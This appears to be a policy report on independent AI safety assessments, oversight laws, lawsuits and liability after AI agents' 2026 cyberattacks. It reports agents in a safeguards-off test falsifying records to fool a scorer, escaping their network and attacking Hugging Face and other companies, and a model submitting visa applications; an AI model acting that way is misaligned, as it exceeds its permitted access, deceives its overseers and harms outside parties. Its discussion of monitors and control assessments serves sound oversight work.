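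Regular changes of auditor would reduce an auditor's hope of being rehired. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation when Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, but the final law did not include it. Rotation would have a major drawback in AI, because a new assessor might need weeks to learn how a company's systems work.

### Six checks for an assessment

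These cases suggest six questions to ask before relying on an outside assessment:

1. Who selected the assessor and the individual staff?
2. Who pays, and could the assessor gain from the company in another way?
3. What may the assessor see, and who can refuse a request for more?
4. Whom may the assessor talk to, and does the company know who talked?
5. Who controls what the assessor publishes, and when?
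6. Does future access depend on a friendly report?

A company doesn't need a perfect answer to every question. It may have good reasons to screen assessors for security risks, for example. But it should not make the final decision on all six questions, because it could then shape the result without asking for a particular conclusion.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in embedded assessors with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

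OpenAI then published four priority areas and seven principles for assessors on 22 September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but the contract should set a deadline. Without one, a company could keep a finding private until after a launch or a share sale.

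In October, METR proposed a way to assess how badly a developer's AI agents might behave. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR wanted assessors to see about as much of the code and infrastructure as the developer's own researchers see when they work on such problems. That would cover the company's simulation tools and the code it uses for training. The blog thezvi reports that METR also asked to analyse internal incidents and used the Hugging Face attack as its example.

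On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organization's access as not comparable to an employee's.

### Selection and payment

OpenAI chose all four organisations, and it must approve each member of Transluce's team. It may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use a vague security concern to keep out a tough critic. Transluce could make this harder by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and on which grounds.

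Transluce and its staff are not taking any payment for the assessment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks, which the staff need to work without taking data off the premises.

Goodfire's position is more complicated. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

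*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has influenced Goodfire's findings. But Goodfire is working more like a contractor than an auditor, and OpenAI should not present Goodfire's work as independent verification.

### Access to models and records

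Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Its staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' reasoning in full. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts of past training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for further access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

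That last term is valuable because if OpenAI declined to show the records of a particular run, readers would at least know that no independent assessor had checked it.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the work will cover training, tests and internal use. The agreed materials include code, datasets and the rewards that models received in training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

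Apollo and OpenAI may already disagree about how much their safety pilot covers. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, a reassuring result would be weak evidence about OpenAI's other models.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can decide what to prioritise within that run and take samples of the model at different stages, along with transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

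### Interviews with staff

Documents may not show why someone let a test continue, so an assessor also needs to talk to the people involved. Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else at OpenAI who approaches them.

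This rule is a serious weakness. If an on-call engineer without authorisation wanted to explain why a test should not have restarted, the assessors would have to tell OpenAI before discussing it in depth. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they shared with outsiders, few employees are likely to take that risk.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show whether anyone had argued for keeping a safeguard on, or had wanted a score in time for a launch. Assessors could check this if OpenAI gave them access to just the channels used by the team that requested the run and the team that responded to alerts.

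OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can publish what an employee says in an informal conversation if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Formal confirmation can prevent an assessor from publishing a misunderstanding or a rumour. It also gives the company some control over the most sensitive evidence, since there may be no other way to prove an employee's account of a private conversation. Apollo's right to disclose refusals reduces this problem, but a reader told only that OpenAI declined to confirm something can't tell whether it mattered.

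### Control over publication

OpenAI's publication terms have improved since 2025. The contract excerpts it published that year required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and made both the terms of the agreement and the results of tests on unreleased models confidential. An assessor under that contract might not have been free to disclose how little it had seen.

Other companies have also had a say in what assessors publish. Before METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it gave each participating company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

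Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce can describe the conditions they worked under. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but they can explain how the removals affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training encourages and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect the models' reasoning about subversion.

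Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal research model powered most of the agents in the July attack, so a similar clause would have kept most of METR and Redwood Research's findings from the public.

The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete report. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. This gives people with authority the full evidence, though outsiders would still depend on them to act.

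### Job offers and future access

An assessor who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. A cooling-off period can reduce this problem by making people wait before they move between an assessment organisation and a company it assesses. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols. A reviewer should check that any cooling-off rule covers consulting work and job discussions as well as employment, and that it applies in both directions.

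An assessor may also worry about losing access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect releases, but they have not agreed the details. Transluce therefore has an incentive not to upset OpenAI during the pilot, however honest its staff are.

OpenAI could remove most of this pressure by signing the second agreement before it sees the first report. It could still keep the right to end the work for a serious breach, such as a leak of secrets, as long as someone outside management decides whether a breach occurred.

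### How the assessments compare

None of the four November assessments is mainly about dangerous-capability tests. The last column shows how much each could help someone judging a safeguards-off run.

| Assessment | Access | Main weakness | Use for judging a safeguards-off run |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, July incident | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board | Little time, and no question about why OpenAI ran the test | Good evidence of what the agents did, but not of OpenAI's motive |
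| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, records and employees | OpenAI authorises the interviews | May show whether models try to undermine controls |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples and records from one very large training run | Narrower than METR's proposal | May show whether monitoring misses misbehaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | It can't publish results on internal models | Little, since it reviews tests of alignment and not of hacking ability |
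| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Little, though its tools could help to explain misbehaviour |
| Anthropic's programme | Employee-level access, according to its pledge | The value depends on how fully Anthropic keeps the pledge | Potentially high, if assessors can read messages and approvals |

METR and Redwood's visit after the July incident is the most relevant example for a safeguards-off run. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first gave the investigators only two days on site, then invited them back twice. The extra days helped, but an investigator who needs a new invitation to continue is in a weak position. A better agreement would let the assessor extend the visit, up to a fixed limit, if important questions remain unanswered.

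Mother Jones argues that OpenAI has too much control over the November assessments for them to be truly independent. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. The thezvi post is more positive, calling the agreements a useful first step with credible partners, but it concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. It also notes that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which matters most for a test like the one in July.

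### OpenAI's reasons for limiting access

OpenAI says its terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality. The security concern is real, since someone with an employee's access could steal a model or let an attacker in. According to EconoTimes, the Financial Times reported that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems are highly vulnerable to state hackers. Each additional person with access adds to that risk.

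Security can justify background checks, company devices and a ban on taking data home, but it is a much weaker reason for the company to choose which employees an assessor can interview. For example, an assessor can ask why a run continued on 27 June without having a copy of the model.

Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what an assessor publishes than what it sees. Financial auditors routinely examine confidential records without publishing them. An assessor of AI models could do the same if it agreed not to work for a competitor for some time afterwards.

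OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A short pilot is a sensible way to discover practical problems. But Altman promised employee-like access when no standards existed either, and METR's October proposal gave OpenAI a detailed starting point. The lack of a standard is therefore a better explanation for the differences between assessors' terms than for the failure of all of them to meet the promise.

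### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published *AEF-1*, a general standard that sets minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. The company being assessed must not have organisational or financial control over the assessor, and the assessor must disclose possible conflicts of interest. A checklist helps readers see whether an evaluation met the conditions. Transluce will use *AEF-1* to document its work at OpenAI.

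The forum has also published an open letter on embedded assessors, which calls on companies to use assessors that are "meaningfully independent". The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's own members meet this description. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces links between these members, AI companies and the charities of wealthy people who invest in those companies. Staff also move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust an oil-industry watchdog with similar connections.

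People involved in the project responded by pointing him to *AEF-1*. He read it and published a second critique on 3 December, which identifies several gaps in the rules:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or a pending job offer.
- The rule against financial control covers the company under assessment, but not its competitors.
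- The standard has no way to stop a company from using future access as a reward.
- Donors to an assessor can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The first gap has already affected an assessment of Anthropic. In November, before Anthropic's share listing, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still recorded that nobody working on the evaluation was employed there. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this. METR therefore appears to have revealed more than the checklist required, but readers shouldn't have to rely on assessors to volunteer such information.

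This gap would be easy to close. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and *AEF-1* could adopt a similar period and also cover any employment discussions during the assessment. Medical guideline committees offer a model for less severe conflicts. Under rules from two American heart associations, a committee member with ties to a relevant company can join a discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

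The problem with donors is harder to solve. Few people outside the AI industry know enough to assess a frontier model, and few donors without an interest in AI are likely to pay for the work. Excluding everyone with a past connection could leave no qualified assessors. Bak-Coleman's network of links shows opportunities for influence but doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding. He acknowledges that the network isn't exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to help compile it.

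Refusing a company's money does not settle whether an assessor is independent if the assessor's main donor owns shares in that company. A central pool like the one used to pay environmental auditors in Gujarat would help, provided that several companies had to contribute and none could decide where its money went.

### How much assurance a safeguards-off run needs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels that describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company. The first is a time-limited audit of a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and look at risks across the whole company. The highest level involves continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

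The level a safeguards-off run requires depends on the claim being checked. An auditor at the first level could probably confirm that the classifiers were off and the monitoring was on, if the logs came directly from the test system. The auditor could also repeat a few tasks with and without the system prompt to check whether it needed to be removed.

Checking a claim that the run served a safety purpose requires at least the second level. The auditor would have to talk to the people who approved the test and see the records that could reveal a commercial motive, such as the original request and the bonus criteria. None of the November agreements clearly provides this access.

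Verifying that the company has disclosed every run is harder still. Someone could omit a failed test or a second version of the model from the records they hand over. Even OpenAI overlooked a running version of its research model in July. An auditor would need records of computing use that staff couldn't edit, and probably continuous access, so this claim belongs near the top of the scale.

A board that wants an answer about one past run could commission a second-level audit without waiting for the highest level, and ask the auditor to state which claims remain unproven. The board's safety committee should choose the auditor and agree the fee in advance, because the managers who approved the run have an interest in the result.

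Assessors can also give advice before a test begins, when it can still prevent harm. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it estimated the model's worst-case abilities. OpenAI says it gave them several weeks to examine the method, recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others. A company could do the same before a safeguards-off run by giving an assessor the list of safeguards it plans to remove, the reason for each removal and the controls that will replace them. The assessor's objections would then be on record before anyone knew the test results.

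## What laws and liability add

An outside assessor can object to a test, but only legal power can make a company stop or pay. In July 2026, no AI law clearly required OpenAI to run its ExploitGym tests differently. California has since sued the company under much older laws. The federal government has opened an inquiry and signed a voluntary agreement with the industry. It has also ordered companies to report incidents, but has not named a penalty for failing to do so.

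### What the AI laws required in July

| Law or code | Covers internal testing? | Requires an outside auditor? | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025) | Mostly not, until the model is on the market | No | "Without undue delay" | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
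| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, July 2025) | Partly, with lighter tests during development | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Partly, through rules on internal use | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Partly | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

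The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It therefore probably did not cover the research model behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI never meant to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a product, so the Act's duties to manage risks and report serious incidents would have applied to it if OpenAI sold it in the EU. But the European Commission could not fine providers of such models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack.

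OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives a company five days to report an incident to the EU's AI Office after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. It told the public on 21 July, so the deadline would not have brought the news out any sooner.

SB 53 comes closer to covering the July run. It requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, but this does little to constrain a company that promised nothing specific about containing its tests. The law also doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve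 a test.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July attack under SB 53. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The attack might fit one category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July agents falsified records and escaped their network. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that the danger was far below the law's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

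Shorter deadlines could still matter in a similar case. If the internal intrusion that OpenAI's responders found on 27 June had been reportable, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, a week before OpenAI restarted the tests. A regulator could then have asked why the agents behaved this way, although neither state law requires official approval for a restart. A duty to stop testing when containment fails and to get independent approval before resuming would have been more useful than any of these reporting rules.

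SB 53 also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. It doesn't protect staff who share information with an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed was about that kind of sharing.

Two California bills concern AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill was in force in July 2026, and neither would have required OpenAI to hire an auditor for the run. Anyone relying on Illinois' SB 315 should first check its final text and starting date.

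### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name the administration prefers to artificial intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to:

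1. monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. have an independent board committee receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The first commitment describes what went wrong in July. The fourth would have changed little at OpenAI, because its board already had an independent safety committee.

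The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor, limit the audit to finished products and still claim to have kept its promise.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company advertises safety controls to customers that it doesn't have, a regulator may be able to treat the claim as deceptive. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses this approach to challenge the company's earlier assurances.

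OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organisations are the clearest step that a signatory has linked to the accord. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord, and they partly fulfil the third commitment. The accord also calls for the companies to meet and set standards, which the joint body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could do.

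In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents. It acted after Anthropic revealed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the force called reporting a national security obligation, but its statement gave no enforcement mechanism or penalty. A company that feared bad publicity might still stay silent.

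### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two general laws. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and continuing to test despite evidence that its protections were too weak.

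The second is the law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI can answer that measuring a dangerous ability protects the public. But the state can accept this and still argue that OpenAI could have measured the same ability with better monitoring and containment.

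The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta publicly called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be as minor as an agent opening a web page that was off limits. But according to the state's account in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The count would be more useful with a record of what each agent reached, how long staff took to notice and which safeguards were off.

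The complaint's opening paragraphs repeat Bonta's claim that OpenAI put growth before safety, but cite no internal document linking the July run to a launch, a sale or a published score. The allegation that the attack was foreseeable has better support, given what OpenAI's staff knew by 27 June. OpenAI can reply that agents taking over an internal service did not mean they would attack another company.

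The case could produce the evidence that outside assessors have lacked. A court can order a company to hand over messages and make its staff testify under oath, including the people who requested the run and approved its restart. The state says it has received little so far. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

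OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and he points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, but those don't show whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were accurate.

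California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The penalties would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties could total $400,000, or about 16 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who received a misleading statement, the penalties could reach $2.5 billion per defendant.

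An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. For example, a judge could require monitoring during every high-risk test or an independent check before a restart. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other companies would probably study it closely.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is investigating whether AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. It took early steps before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, according to a source cited in *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express). The agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency had not said at that point whether it had found any violations.

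On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal document demands, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Curi's source also said that the agency planned to make top executives testify. The marketing materials could help show whether a company used, or planned to use, a safeguards-off score in its advertising.

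The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that companies should be liable for harm their AI products cause, arguing that people don't blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do. The tool comparison fits a customer who orders a cyberattack better than it fits the July run, in which the agents ignored their instructions. A closer comparison for that run would be a company that tests a dangerous machine behind a weak fence. Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more focused on US industry leadership than on regulation. That second role makes a published explanation of the inquiry's outcome more important, though it doesn't show that he will treat the companies leniently.

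### How liability changes a company's decision

Liability makes a company pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people, which gives it a reason to adopt worthwhile controls it might have skipped. It also leaves the choice of controls to the company, which usually knows more about its models than a legislator does.

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its test causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand treats a missing precaution as careless if

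*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. An instruction to stay within bounds costs almost nothing, so a company would struggle to defend leaving it out unless it distorted the measurement. With more expensive controls, the argument would turn on the company's estimate of *P*, and strict liability would spare the court from having to check that estimate.

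Liability works less well when the damage is very large. Suppose a test has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the company could pay at most $20 billion:

| What happens | Cost to the company if the disaster occurs |
|---|---|
| It pays for everything | $100 billion |
| It runs out of money | $20 billion |
| Victims also have only a 50 per cent chance of proving their case | $10 billion on average |
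| Payment also comes eight years later, without interest | About $4.7 billion in today's money |

The last row assumes that the company discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year. Before the test, the expected damage is $100 million (a 0.1 per cent chance of $100 billion in damage), but the company expects to bear only about $4.7 million of it. It would therefore refuse to spend $10 million on a control that eliminated the risk.

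Some of these problems have partial remedies. Courts can add interest to damages for the delay, and legislators can make companies keep tamper-proof records so that victims can prove what happened. If only half of all victims can prove their case, doubling the damages would restore the company's incentive to prevent harm. Higher damages don't help once a company has run out of money, but compulsory insurance would help, up to the limit of the policy. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules have an advantage over liability when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit.

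The incidents of 2026 show how a company might escape a lawsuit. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked hadn't noticed, so they could hardly have sued. The known damage was also small compared with what the same agents might have done in a hospital or a bank. A company pays damages for the harm that occurred, so a near miss can cost it very little.

Liability may also discourage honesty. California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and a company watching the case might conclude that it is safer to publish less or look less hard for incidents. Requiring companies to report incidents, with serious penalties if they don't, would reduce that temptation. Courts could also lower penalties for companies that report quickly and fully.

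### Objections to mandatory rules

One argument against mandatory rules is that testing methods are still too immature to write into law. For example, a law that required companies to run the whole ExploitGym benchmark would have made its impossible tasks compulsory too. Rules about containment are easier to defend, because companies can keep reliable logs, stop after an escape and warn the people affected even while testing methods are unsettled.

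Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that takes a more flexible approach. It would license independent verifiers to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The verifiers could change their methods as models improved. Someone would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and a government is better placed to do this than a verifier paid by the industry.

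Another objection is that large companies can afford audits and lawyers more easily than small ones, so strict rules could protect them from competition. An opinion column in the Financial Express warns against imposing costs on smaller firms that were designed for technology giants, and recommends more scrutiny for uses that can do more harm. SB 53 addresses the cost problem by applying its main duties only to high-revenue companies. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a test is, since a small company could run a very capable open model without safeguards and give it internet access. A better rule would apply the strictest requirements to any company that runs such a test, whatever its size.

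The hardest objection to answer is that companies may capture their auditors. Freedman and Hadfield want a market for verification, which they expect would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A market could build expertise outside the AI companies, but if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, the most lenient ones could get the most business. Polluting factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, many of whom filed false reports.

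Freedman and Hadfield compare AI companies with Boeing, which would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. However, the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. A licensing law for AI would need to prevent a similar failure of oversight, for example by adopting the terms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

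Insurers could put pressure on both companies and verifiers. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for it, whereas an auditor on a fixed fee may lose nothing by missing it. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers can't price catastrophic AI risks today because they have no trusted independent assessments. Verification could therefore make insurance possible, and companies with poor containment would pay higher premiums. But insurers would probably cap their payouts, so the public would still bear part of the largest losses.

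Even a strict verifier could miss a problem like July's if it reviewed the company only once a year. To affect decisions like those of 27 June and 7 July, a verifier would have to test the stop procedure in advance and get a report as soon as containment failed.
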